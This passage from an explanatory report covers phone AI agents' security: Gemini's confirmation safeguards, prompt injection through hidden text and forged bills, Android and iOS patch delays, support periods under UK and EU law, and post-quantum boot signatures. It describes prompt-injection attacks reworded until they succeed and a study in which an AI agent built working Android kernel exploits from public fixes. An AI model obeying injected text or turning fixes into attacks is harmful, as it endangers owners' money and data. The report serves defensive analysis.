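| Gemini starts automating a task only when the owner tells it to | None, because the owner asked for the payment |
| Gemini can use only the apps the owner allows | None, if the owner has allowed the mail and bank apps |
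| Gemini asks for confirmation before making a purchase | Stops the payment if the owner notices the wrong account |
| The owner can watch Gemini work, and a notification stays visible while it runs | Gives an attentive owner another chance to notice |
| A planned activity history will show which assistants ran in the past 24 hours and which apps they used | Helps an investigation afterwards |

Confirmation before purchases is the most important of these. Google says Gemini is "designed to require" it but doesn't specify whether the model or fixed software determines what counts as a purchase. If the model does, hidden text might cause it to misclassify a transfer, though the bank's fingerprint requirement would still apply.

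Google is also building protections into Android against prompt injection, and it compares them to Chrome's protections for automatic browsing. According to Ahn and Lee, one of Chrome's protections limits which websites an agent may read and act on during a task.

A similar limit would be harder to apply across a phone's apps. Many apps display web pages inside their own windows. Ahn and Lee inspected what Android's accessibility interface passes to an agent from such a page and found the name of the app but not the website that supplied each piece of text. An agent relying on this information could not tell whether a line came from the page or from an advertisement embedded in it.

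## How a security fix reaches a phone

A fix for a phone's kernel doesn't protect an agent until the phone installs it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming public and a given phone installing it. During that time, an attacker can read the fix, work out the flaw it corrects and attack phones that haven't installed the fix yet.

### From the Linux project to the phone

Android's kernel is a version of Linux, which programmers around the world develop in public. Shehada and Qian (2026), in *Aftershock*, traced how Linux fixes reach Google's Pixel phones. Acar, Tuncay and colleagues (2024), in *50 Shades of Support*, described the later stages for other makers. A fix for a flaw in Linux travels roughly like this:

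1. Someone finds the flaw and reports it, and Linux developers publish corrected code that anyone can read. The flaw typically gets a CVE number, its entry in a public catalogue, days or weeks later.
2. The developers copy the fix into the older versions of Linux that they maintain for years. Google merges those versions into Android's common kernel.
3. Google builds a standard kernel for phones from a dated branch, a copy of the common kernel that afterwards receives only selected fixes.
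4. The phone maker combines this kernel with the chip maker's drivers and its own changes, then tests and signs the result.
5. In some regions, a carrier approves the update for phones sold under its brand.
6. The phone downloads the update, and the owner installs it.

Fixes for the chip maker's drivers and for flaws in phone makers' own code, like those Maar found, skip the Linux stages.

The dated branches can delay a fix even on a phone that gets regular updates. A branch with the fix for one flaw was available on 1 July 2026, but the Pixel 10 was still using an older branch on 15 September. In those 76 days, Google released three firmware versions for the phone, two of which updated the kernel, and all three still had the flaw.

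Other makers have far more versions to prepare. Acar and colleagues counted every combination of Samsung model, country and carrier, and estimated that each security update needs about 20,000 versions.

### Android's bulletins and the dispute over early access

Google lists Android's flaws in security bulletins, and each phone displays a security patch level, a date showing which bulletins its software covers. According to Google's *Android Security Bulletin* (March 2026), a phone with a patch level of 5 March 2026 or later has fixes for everything in that bulletin. Google also promised to release the source code of the fixes within 48 hours.

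Each Android security bulletin has two patch levels. One ends in 01 and covers Android's own system components. The other ends in 05 and adds fixes for flaws in particular products, such as Qualcomm's closed-source software. Acar and colleagues found that Samsung, Xiaomi and Oppo typically used the 01 level and Google the 05 level.

A bank sees the phone's patch level in an attestation certificate, but a phone that truthfully reports the latest level can still have a known kernel flaw that lets an ordinary app take control. Shehada and Qian built working attacks on Android from 17 Linux flaws, and only three of those flaws had appeared in a bulletin by October 2026.

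In April 2025, phone makers learned of flaws at least a month before publication, according to the Android Open Source Project. Some makers still couldn't keep up, and Android Authority reports that many promise fixes for their cheaper phones only every two or three months. Google responded with its Risk-Based Update System, which puts the most urgent fixes in monthly bulletins and most others in larger quarterly ones. Makers now get up to three months' notice, according to GrapheneOS. They may send the fixes to customers immediately if they keep the details and source code secret until the bulletin is published.

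The longer notice gives makers more time to test. GrapheneOS's developers object that it also gives attackers more time if someone leaks the details. Red Hot Cyber described that risk as hypothetical when it reported the change. The developers also object that, even without a leak, anyone can compare the new program with the old one once one maker ships a fix, and work out what changed. GrapheneOS says people in its community have already done this, and it wants Google to publish source code soon after telling the makers.

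GrapheneOS isn't a neutral party, because it competes with Google's version of Android and promotes its own early fixes. Early access clearly shortens the gap only on phones whose makers use it. When GrapheneOS began shipping fixes early, it believed it was the first. It has since said that Samsung's flagships and Google's Pixels also get some of them early. Owners of other phones have to wait while the fixes are already in circulation.

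GrapheneOS also reports that Google is cutting back fixes for older versions of Android. Google now finds most of the flaws itself, largely with AI. It will fix those flaws in Android 16 and 17 only if they are critical and pose an imminent risk. It still supplies fixes back to Android 14 for serious flaws that outsiders report.

### Apple's shorter path

Apple designs the iPhone's main chip, writes its operating system and distributes the updates, so most fixes don't have to pass from one company to another. Much of the remaining delay came from Apple's choice to hold many fixes for the next planned version of iOS.

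In June 2026, Apple began releasing security fixes earlier. Schwarzenbach (2026), in *Gefahr durch KI*, reports that iOS 26.5.2 included fixes originally planned for iOS 26.6. Across Apple's systems, the early updates fixed nearly 30 flaws, according to SC Media's *Apple releases early security updates, citing AI-driven exploit acceleration* (2026). Some were in the kernel, and four, which researchers had found with AI tools, were in WebKit, the software that displays web pages in Safari and other apps. Apple knew of no attacks using any of the flaws. According to IANS's *Apple to release software updates earlier to tackle AI-driven cyber threats* (2026), Apple released the fixes early because AI shortens the time between the publication of a fix and the first attacks on phones without it.

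Apple also sends small fixes between ordinary updates through a feature called Background Security Improvements. It can update parts of the system including Safari, WebKit and various system libraries, according to SecurityWeek. The feature appears to replace Rapid Security Responses, which Apple introduced in 2023 and rarely used, according to heise online's *Background Security Improvements*. Apple released the first of the new fixes, for WebKit, on 17 March 2026. Apple's *About the security content of Background Security Improvements for iOS 26.3.1* (2026) notes that the fixes are available only for the latest version of each operating system.

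A quick WebKit fix is useful to an agent that opens links from emails. Kernel fixes still appear to need a full update.

### Which parts an update can change

| Part of the phone | Who supplies the fix | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | The app's developer | App store |
| Android system modules | Google | Google Play, without waiting for the phone maker or carrier |
| Kernel and pKVM hypervisor | Linux developers and Google, then the phone maker | Full system update |
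| Secure-world software | Its supplier, then the phone maker | Full system update |
| Secure-element firmware | The maker of the secure element | Usually a system update, if the chip accepts new firmware |
| Read-only boot code | Nobody | Only in a new phone |

Google has split parts of Android into modules so that it can update them directly. Acar and colleagues counted 25 of these modules. The kernel isn't one of them, so fixes for the flaws that do the most damage to an agent's privacy generally take longer to reach phones.

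Updating a trusted app in the secure world isn't enough on phones that lack rollback counters for such apps, because an attacker may be able to load the old, vulnerable version. Not all secure elements can be updated either. Google could update the Titan M, but nobody can update older YubiKeys.

### Updating the agent

An agent may have three parts that change on different schedules. Its app usually comes from an app store, although an agent built into the system, such as Siri AI, depends largely on system updates. A model that runs on the phone may be a separate download of several gigabytes. A cloud model's provider updates it on its own servers, so every user gets the new version without installing anything.

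A phone can therefore run an agent updated this week on a kernel from last year. The new agent may be good at spotting forged bills, but a malicious app could use an old kernel flaw to read the agent's memory or change the account number it enters. On a phone with a current kernel and an old model, the malicious app would fail, but the agent might accept a forged bill. The patch level in the phone's settings doesn't show whether the model is outdated.

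The company that signs an agent's updates can change what the agent does. A signature shows who approved the code, but not whether the code is harmless. If the developer signs a version that copies the owner's emails to a server, the phone will accept it as genuine. That version can also read the agent's sealed storage, because it comes from the same signer. Someone who steals the signing key can do the same, and so can a government that can force the company to use it.

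The phone maker has even more power, because it signs the kernel that every agent runs on. On phones with pKVM, it can also change the hypervisor. The provider of a cloud model can change the model without the phone checking a signature.

Refusing updates would leave known flaws open, so owners need other ways to limit what the signer of an update can install. Attestation can give a bank the hash of an agent's code, and the bank could reject versions that no outside expert has examined. A public log of every signed release would make it harder to secretly send one person a special version. Requiring the owner's PIN for new firmware, as Android recommends for secure elements, stops the signer from installing it alone.

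### How long Android fixes take

Studies of Android's patch gap start the clock at different points. Acar and colleagues studied how long makers took to release the fixes in Google's bulletins, using 367,000 update records. Maar, Draschbacher and colleagues (2025), in *The Doom of Device Drivers*, counted from the publication of fixes for chip makers' drivers, and Shehada and Qian from the original Linux fix:

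| Study | Sample | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Acar and colleagues | 599 devices from Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo and Google, 2014–2023 | 24 days for phones with monthly updates, 41 with quarterly and 63 with twice-yearly |
| Maar and colleagues | 131 phones from seven makers, up to December 2024 | For use-after-free flaws, an average of at least 4 months at Samsung and 7 at Xiaomi |
| Shehada and Qian | 8 fixes that reached the Pixel 9 or Pixel 10, for flaws disclosed in 2024–2026 | Median of 181 days |

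Delays are much longer when measured from the first public fix than from the bulletin. Attackers can begin work once a fix is public, so the longer figures are the better guide to risk. The bulletin-based figures mainly measure how promptly makers deliver the fixes Google has asked for, and many makers do reasonably well by that standard. Microsoft, whose Intune service manages phones for employers, found that most of the 100 models most common on the service had updates available by the end of the month after the bulletin. But Acar and colleagues found delays of up to 300 days on some phones that makers still supported.

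Maar and colleagues searched the phones' firmware for 21 known driver flaws. In the newest firmware they had for each phone, 61.4% of the phones still had at least one of the flaws. The share was 71.4% for Xiaomi and 45.5% for Samsung, but many Samsung phones lack the hardware that these drivers control. Among phones that have the hardware, the share was 79.5% for Xiaomi and 74.1% for Samsung.

The researchers warn against comparing these two makers with the other five, because in some cases they had only older firmware for those five. They also found that flaws often disappeared only when a maker released a new model with newer drivers, most noticeably at Xiaomi. Use-after-free fixes took more than eight months on average to reach phones with MediaTek chips, compared with between four and five months for phones with Qualcomm chips.

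The Pixel result is surprising because Google makes both the phone and its version of Android. Fixes that reached Google's kernel branches after release took a median of only 21.5 days, so most of the delay came between those branches and Google's phones. The Pixel median is based on just eight cases, a very small sample, but it also leaves out nine cases in which the phone still had no fix, half of them after at least 154 days.

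### How many known flaws are open at once

A simple formula gives a rough idea of what the patch gap means for an owner:

```
average open flaws = exploited flaws per year × patch gap in years

10 a year, 90-day gap:   10 × 90/365 ≈ 2.5
10 a year, 14-day gap:   10 × 14/365 ≈ 0.4
```

Each flaw stays open for the length of the gap, so ten flaws a year with a 90-day gap add up to 900 days of exposure. Dividing by 365 gives an average of about 2.5 flaws open on any one day. The inputs are illustrative, and the formula assumes that flaws arrive at a steady rate and every fix takes equally long.

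Shehada and Qian's results provide some real numbers. They exploited 17 flaws from a 33-month period, or about 6.2 a year:

```
181-day gap (Pixel phones):              6.2 × 181/365 ≈ 3.1
21.5-day gap (Google's kernel branches): 6.2 × 21.5/365 ≈ 0.4
```

Researchers exploited these flaws in tests, and criminals may not have used all of them. The figure of 3.1 is probably too high for any single phone, because the flaws affected different kernel versions. The flaws were also clustered in time, with ten of the 17 CVE numbers dating from 2026.

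On the day Google released them, 64.1% of the Pixel firmware versions that Shehada and Qian examined contained at least one of 17 flaws with an already public CVE entry. Even an owner who installed every update immediately would often have had a phone with a known, exploitable flaw.

### How AI changed the pace in 2026

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the number of CVEs recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November. The total covers all kinds of software, not just phones. According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, compared with the website CVE.ICU's count of 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to people using AI to search for flaws.

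Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* identified 495 flaws for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published in that period, down from 1.9% a year earlier. AI-discovered flaws were no more likely to be exploited. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061, or 1.3%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. The number of flaws exploited within 31 days of publication also stayed about the same. VulnCheck found about 200, compared with 194 and 196 in the previous two years.

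These figures are less reassuring than they look because they stop in June. VulnCheck's percentage implies about 35,000 CVEs in the first half of the year, so nearly two thirds of the 100,000 came later. In November, VulnCheck still put the exploited share at about 1.4%. If that applies to all 100,000, attackers have exploited about 1,400 flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, concluded that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation.

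AI has also made it much cheaper to turn a published fix into an attack. Shehada and Qian narrowed 10,301 Linux flaws to 152 that seemed relevant to Android. For each one, they gave an AI agent the public fix and a virtual Android phone. The agent, which ran on a publicly available OpenAI model, first had to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app. It succeeded with 38 flaws. It then had to build an app that took full control of the phone and read a protected file. The researchers blocked web searches so the agent couldn't copy existing attacks, and a separate program tested each app on a fresh virtual phone.

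The agent built working attacks for 17 flaws, at a median of 14.3 hours and $321 each. Including failures, the cost came to $1,692 per working attack. The agent also adapted nine of the attacks to real Pixel 9 and Pixel 10 phones and succeeded in 12 of 14 trials. Most of the failed attempts reached the spending limit of $1,250 per flaw, so an attacker with a larger budget could probably exploit more flaws.

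An attacker with this kind of system can do the work in less than a day, but defenders take months to make that work useless. Phone makers could use the same method to identify urgent Linux fixes, as Shehada and Qian suggest. They would still have to test and deliver the fixes. GrapheneOS claims that Google is already overwhelmed by the number of flaws AI has found.

### Faster patches and prompt injection

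A developer can patch some of the weaknesses that make prompt injection dangerous. An update could make an agent check an app's signature before opening it, which would have stopped Doubao from opening counterfeit apps. It could also add a fixed payment limit or switch to a newer model that resists known attacks. If the model runs in the cloud, these improvements can reach every user within hours.

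But developers can't patch a model to stop it from confusing instructions with data, as they can fix a driver by adding a missing check. An attacker can reword the attack until it works again, as Jin and colleagues' system did.

Kernel patches help when deceiving the agent is only the first step of an attack. For example, hidden text in an email might get the agent to open a web page that exploits a flaw in the browser and then one in the kernel. If the phone has fixes for both flaws, the agent may still open the page, but the attacker can't use those flaws to take over the phone. Kernel patches don't stop the forged electricity bill, which doesn't exploit the kernel.

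## Support periods: what makers promise and what the law requires

A phone's support period is how long its maker promises to supply security updates. Once the updates stop, the phone's patch gap becomes permanent, because kernel flaws found later will not be fixed. Google and Samsung now promise seven years for their flagship phones, and Apple promises at least five. These periods start around the time a model goes on sale, so someone who buys the phone later gets updates for less time.

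### What the makers promise

Google promises seven years of operating system and security updates for the Pixel 8 and every later Pixel. The period starts when the model first goes on sale in Google's US online store. The Pixel 11 went on sale on 20 August 2026 (Gonzales, 2026, *Google's Pixel 11 Explained*), so its support should last until August 2033. The Pixel 6 and 7 series get five years. Google launched the Pixel 6 in October 2021, so its guaranteed updates ended in October 2026.

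Samsung has promised "up to 7 years" of updates since January 2024, so owners have to check the term for their own model. Notebookcheck reports that the Galaxy S26 Ultra will get updates until 28 February 2033. BGR's *Here's When Samsung's Galaxy S26 Will Stop Getting Software Updates* dates the phone's worldwide release to 11 March 2026, which would put the end of updates 11 days short of seven years.

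Apple's commitment is shorter and appears in the compliance statements it publishes for British regulators. Apple's *UK PSTI*, a statement for one iPad model, gives a first supply date of 15 May 2024 and a support period of "Minimum 5 Years" from that date. SecurityWeek reports that the same minimum applies to iPhones released since September 2023. Apple often provides updates for longer. According to heise online's *Despite Ecodesign Regulation*, Apple says it has supplied feature updates for up to six years after a device's release, but this past practice doesn't commit Apple to doing the same in future.

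| Phones | Security updates | Start of the period | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Pixel 8 to Pixel 11 | 7 years | First availability in the US Google Store | "Regular", with no fixed interval |
| Samsung Galaxy S26 series | 7 years | Around the phone's release | Monthly, then quarterly in the final year |
| Apple iPhone 15 and later | At least 5 years | First supply date | No fixed interval |

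Droid Life (2026) describes the drop to quarterly updates as Samsung's usual practice. In September 2026, the Galaxy Z Fold4 and Z Flip4 were on the quarterly list. Some carriers update all Samsung phones only quarterly, so even owners of new models may wait longer for fixes.

Cheaper phones usually get less support. Samsung updates most of its Galaxy A, M and F models quarterly; the exceptions include a few A models it sells to businesses. The British company Nothing promised six years of security updates and three years of Android upgrades for the CMF Phone 2 Pro, a budget phone it released in 2025. Motorola promised three years of security updates and two Android upgrades for the 2025 Moto G.

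These promises give owners little assurance about fixes for the phone's chips. Samsung warns that fixes from chip makers may miss a month's update and arrive in a later one. Google's policy covers "OS and security updates" but doesn't mention chip firmware. A phone can therefore get its monthly update on time and still lack a fix for its graphics driver.

Makers' promises about AI features are even weaker. Google says its updates "may" include new features. Samsung's *How Long Will the Galaxy Z Fold6 and Z Flip6 Be Supported?* promises those phones seven years of Android upgrades, but a new Android version doesn't bring every new AI feature to an old phone. Apple's UK commitment covers only security. If an agent's model runs in the cloud, its provider can also change or withdraw it while the phone has years of support left.

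### Buying a phone two years after its release

Suppose someone buys a Pixel 11 in August 2028, two years after its release, and keeps it for six years:

```
supported years after purchase:  7 − 2 = 5   (until August 2033)
unsupported years of use:        6 − 5 = 1   (until August 2034)
```

If a phone gets seven years of security updates from launch, someone who buys it two years after launch and keeps it for six years will spend the last year without updates. SlashGear's *These Google Pixel Phones Are Officially Too Old For Software Updates* (2026) makes the same point about the Pixel 11 Pro, whose updates end in 2033 regardless of when the owner buys it.

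With a shorter promise, the same habits leave the owner unprotected for much longer:

| Support from launch | Supported years after purchase | Unsupported years of use |
|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 5 | 1 |
| 6 years | 4 | 2 |
| 5 years | 3 | 3 |
| 3 years | 1 | 5 |

The risk for an iPhone is lower than the third row shows if Apple keeps supporting its phones for longer than its minimum support period. Many of the cheapest phones fall in the last row, and their owners may also be the least able to replace them.

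### The UK's duty to disclose

British law requires makers to state how long they will provide security updates but sets no minimum period. The rules come from the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 (PSTI) and regulations made under it in 2023, and took effect on 29 April 2024.

A maker must publish the minimum period for which it will provide security updates, including an end date. A security update means any "software update that protects or enhances the security of a product" (quoted in MacRumors, 2024), a definition that seems broad enough to include chip firmware. The regulations cover smartphones but exempt most laptops and desktop computers, along with tablets that can't connect to a mobile network. A maker that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

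A maker could comply by publishing a very short period, but the law still made Apple publish a minimum. Dave Kleidermacher, a Google vice president of engineering for Android security and privacy, told SecurityWeek that Apple had "never actually committed to a minimum support lifetime at purchase" before then. Kleidermacher, who works for a competitor, was comparing Apple's five years with the seven that Google and Samsung offer on their flagships. The comparison is fair for what each company promises, though not necessarily for the support owners actually receive.

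### The EU's duties to provide updates

The EU's ecodesign rules for smartphones, Regulation 2023/1670, have applied since 20 June 2025. They set a five-year support period that starts when the maker stops placing a model on the EU market, rather than at launch. During that period, updates must be free and available for every unit of the model. Makers must deliver security fixes within four months and new features within six. Both deadlines run from the day the source code of the operating system update becomes public. If the source code stays private, they run from the day the operating system's supplier releases the update or the maker puts it on another of its products.

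The starting date of the five years determines whether the buyer in the example has a year without support. If Google stops supplying the Pixel 11 to the EU in August 2028, the five years end in August 2033, the same month as Google's own promise does. If it supplies the phone for one more year, the five years end in August 2034, and the buyer has no unsupported year.

The regulation sets out what makers must do "if they provide" updates to the operating system, so a maker could argue that it has no duty if it doesn't produce any. But the four-month deadline can start with a release by the operating system's supplier, such as Google, which suggests phone makers are meant to pass on fixes that others have written. heise online reads the rule as a plain requirement for five years of updates. When heise asked Apple for a commitment under the EU rules, the company only referred to its existing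 practice.

The regulation exempts phones for high-security communication and phones with displays that roll up, but it covers folding phones. Each EU country sets its own penalties.

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, covers almost every product with software that can connect to a device or network. It entered into force in December 2024, but most of its duties apply only from 11 December 2027. It requires makers to handle security flaws for at least five years after placing a product on the market, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. If people can expect to use a product for more than five years, the support period should be longer too. Makers must fix flaws "without delay" and provide the fixes for free. Where technically possible, they must separate security updates from new features, so that an owner can install a fix without also accepting new agent features.

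From December 2027, the Act also requires makers to tell buyers, at the time of purchase, the month and year in which support ends. Makers must keep each security update available for at least ten years after its release or for the rest of the support period, whichever is longer. The maximum fine for breaking the main duties is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Phones that a maker places on the market before 11 December 2027 are generally exempt from these duties unless the maker later modifies them substantially. However, since 11 September 2026, makers have had to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products, including older products.

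| | UK PSTI regime | EU ecodesign rules | EU Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply from | 29 April 2024 | 20 June 2025 | 11 December 2027 |
| Main duty on updates | State how long they will last | Provide them | Provide them and state when they end |
| Minimum period | None | 5 years after the maker stops supplying the model | 5 years, or the expected life if shorter |
| Deadline for security fixes | None | 4 months | "Without delay" |
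| Maximum fine | £10 million or 4% of revenue | Set by each country | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |

Of these laws, the Cyber Resilience Act could affect phone agents most directly because it also covers software sold separately from a phone. The developer of an agent app would have to fix the app's flaws throughout a support period, as the phone's maker does. The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, which may be broad enough to include prompt injection. It's unclear how a developer would then comply, since nobody knows how to stop a language model from confusing instructions with data.

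### An agent on an unsupported phone

When the Pixel 11's support ends in August 2033, its kernel, drivers and secure-world software will stop receiving updates. The owner may not notice, because the agent can still read the mail app, operate the bank's app and get new versions from the app store. The agent's cloud model may even get better at spotting forged bills.

Once updates stop, known flaws go unfixed and accumulate. At the rate Shehada and Qian's results imply, the phone would have about six more exploitable flaws by the end of its unsupported year. The real number could be lower, because some new flaws affect only newer kernels. Fixes for newer phones can also help attackers by revealing flaws that the old phone shares.

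When a phone stops getting security updates, the risk from a malicious app grows most, because the app can use an old flaw to take over the kernel and read everything the agent reads. The risk from a thief also grows if someone finds a flaw in the secure element that removes the limit on PIN guesses, since no update will fix it. The forged electricity bill is as dangerous as before.

A bank can tell that a phone has stopped getting updates because the attestation certificate shows its patch level. Play Integrity, the Google service that many apps use for such checks, gives its strongest verdict on Android 13 and later only to phones that have had a security update in the past year. A bank that requires this verdict would start refusing the phone in the example around August 2034, just as its owner gives it up, but one that accepts a weaker verdict might let the owner and the agent carry on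 for years.

Banks decide for themselves whether to accept old phones, but refusing them would shut out customers who can't afford new ones. As a compromise, a bank could set a lower payment limit for phones with an old patch level and enforce it on its own server.

Neither Google's update policy nor Samsung's list of supported models mentions removing an agent's permissions when support ends. That leaves the owner to decide whether to remove the agent's access to the bank's app or cancel any standing authorisation for payments.

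Installing a different operating system helps only partly. GrapheneOS developers had to reverse-engineer Google's December 2026 driver fixes for older Pixels because the source code was late, according to Keverenge. Once Google stops making fixes for a phone, outside developers have none to copy. They can still repair the parts whose source code is public, but they can't sign new firmware for the secure element.

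### What an update can't add

Updates can't change a phone's chips, so even a fully updated phone can keep old flaws and lack newer protections. The boot ROM is "immutable code", according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*, so Apple could never repair the checkm8 flaw on phones it had already sold. Memory Integrity Enforcement needs an A19 chip or later, and heise online's *MIE* reports that Apple can't bring it to older models, so an iPhone 16 will never have it, however long Apple supplies updates.

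An update can sometimes switch on hardware a phone already has, as Google's December 2026 release did with memory tagging on the Pixel 11. It could also add software such as AISeal, but only to a phone that already has the hardware AISeal needs. Arm's realms need a processor built for them, so an update can't add them to a phone without one.

A long support period guarantees repairs to the protections a phone was sold with. A seven-year-old phone may have a fully patched kernel but no way to hide the agent's memory from an attacker who finds a new flaw in that kernel.

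### Signature keys that can't change

The public key that the boot ROM uses to check the first piece of software is also fixed in silicon. Verified boot depends on nobody being able to work out the matching private key. Phones have mostly relied on RSA and elliptic curve signatures, whose security rests on mathematical problems too hard for ordinary computers. A large quantum computer could solve both, though TNW notes that no existing one can break current encryption.

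The replacement for signatures is ML-DSA, a standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It relies on problems involving lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows an efficient way for a quantum computer to solve them. Its main drawback is the size of its keys and signatures. A signature in the middle version, ML-DSA-65, is 3,309 bytes, compared with 96 bytes for the elliptic curve scheme P-384. Google's *Security for the Quantum Era* describes fitting the larger keys into a TEE's limited memory as a major engineering achievement.

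An attacker can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, but he can't forge a signature until he has broken the scheme. Signatures therefore seemed less urgent than encryption, but a phone's boot key has to last as long as the phone. A phone that Google sells in 2026 with seven years of support must still be able to reject forged software in 2033.

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix an affected scheme. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027.

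The companies didn't name the affected schemes or publish their methods, so outsiders can't tell whether the signatures that protect phones are affected. The companies said that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which include ML-DSA. The Financial Times reported that the research did not break RSA-2048. If so, it presumably doesn't break the longer RSA-4096 keys that older Pixels use either.

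If an attacker did learn to forge a phone maker's signatures, he could build a modified version of Android that verified boot would accept as genuine. He would still need physical access to the phone, or control of its kernel, to install it, but after that a restart would no longer end his control. Forged attestation signatures would be easier to use on a large scale, because he could make certificates for phones that don't exist and send them straight to a bank.

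### How far phones have moved

Google began adding ML-DSA, a post-quantum signature algorithm, to Android's verified boot software with Android 17. Simons (2026), in *First Google and US govt, now GrapheneOS isn’t playing around with security*, quotes the GrapheneOS developers as saying that support for ML-DSA arrived in the second quarterly update to Android 17 and that the Pixel 11 has the hardware for it. According to TNW, the phone's Titan M3 chip handles "quantum-safe secure boot", and Google says the Pixel 11 is its first phone to meet NIST's post-quantum standards.

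Earlier Pixels that still get updates use P-384 to check the firmware of the main chip and the secure element. That firmware then checks the operating system with RSA-4096. An update might let the firmware also check an ML-DSA signature on the operating system, but the hardware would still check the firmware with P-384. An attacker who could forge P-384 signatures could replace the firmware and remove the ML-DSA check.

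| Part of the phone's security | Progress by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Start-up on the Pixel 11 | ML-DSA available, with hardware support |
| Start-up on earlier supported Pixels | P-384, then RSA-4096 |
| Android attestation | Move to post-quantum certificates begun in Android 17 |
| Keys that apps create | ML-DSA available through Android's Keystore |
| App signatures | Hybrid signatures, which combine an older scheme with ML-DSA, available in Android 17 |

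Attestation is easier to repair than start-up because banks can change which root certificates their servers trust, as they had to in April 2026. But the phone's secure hardware and every certificate between it and the root also have to support the new signatures. Google has started updating these certificate chains. Post-quantum protection for key exchange during attestation and remote provisioning is still on its roadmap.

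Android accepts an app update only from the signer of the installed version, so an attacker who could forge the developer's signature could replace an agent with a malicious version that inherits its data and permissions. If the signature were hybrid, the attacker would have to forge both of its parts. Google Play generates the new keys for new apps, but developers of existing apps have to opt in.

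Apple has published less about start-up. It uses post-quantum encryption in iMessage and between the iPhone and Apple Watch, and has offered ML-DSA to app developers since iOS 26. In May 2026, it released its ML-DSA code with mathematical proofs that the code follows the standard. None of these steps changes the signature that an iPhone's boot ROM checks.

On 2 December 2026, Apple, Google and six other companies supported the US government's call for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, in a statement that sets no dates for phones (Anthropic, *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*, 2026). The National Security Agency warned the same day that some equipment bought now may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*, 2026). The warning was for operators of government systems,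 but a phone whose boot ROM can check only older signatures has the same problem. If those signatures become insecure before 2033, its owner will have to replace it, even if the maker is still sending updates.
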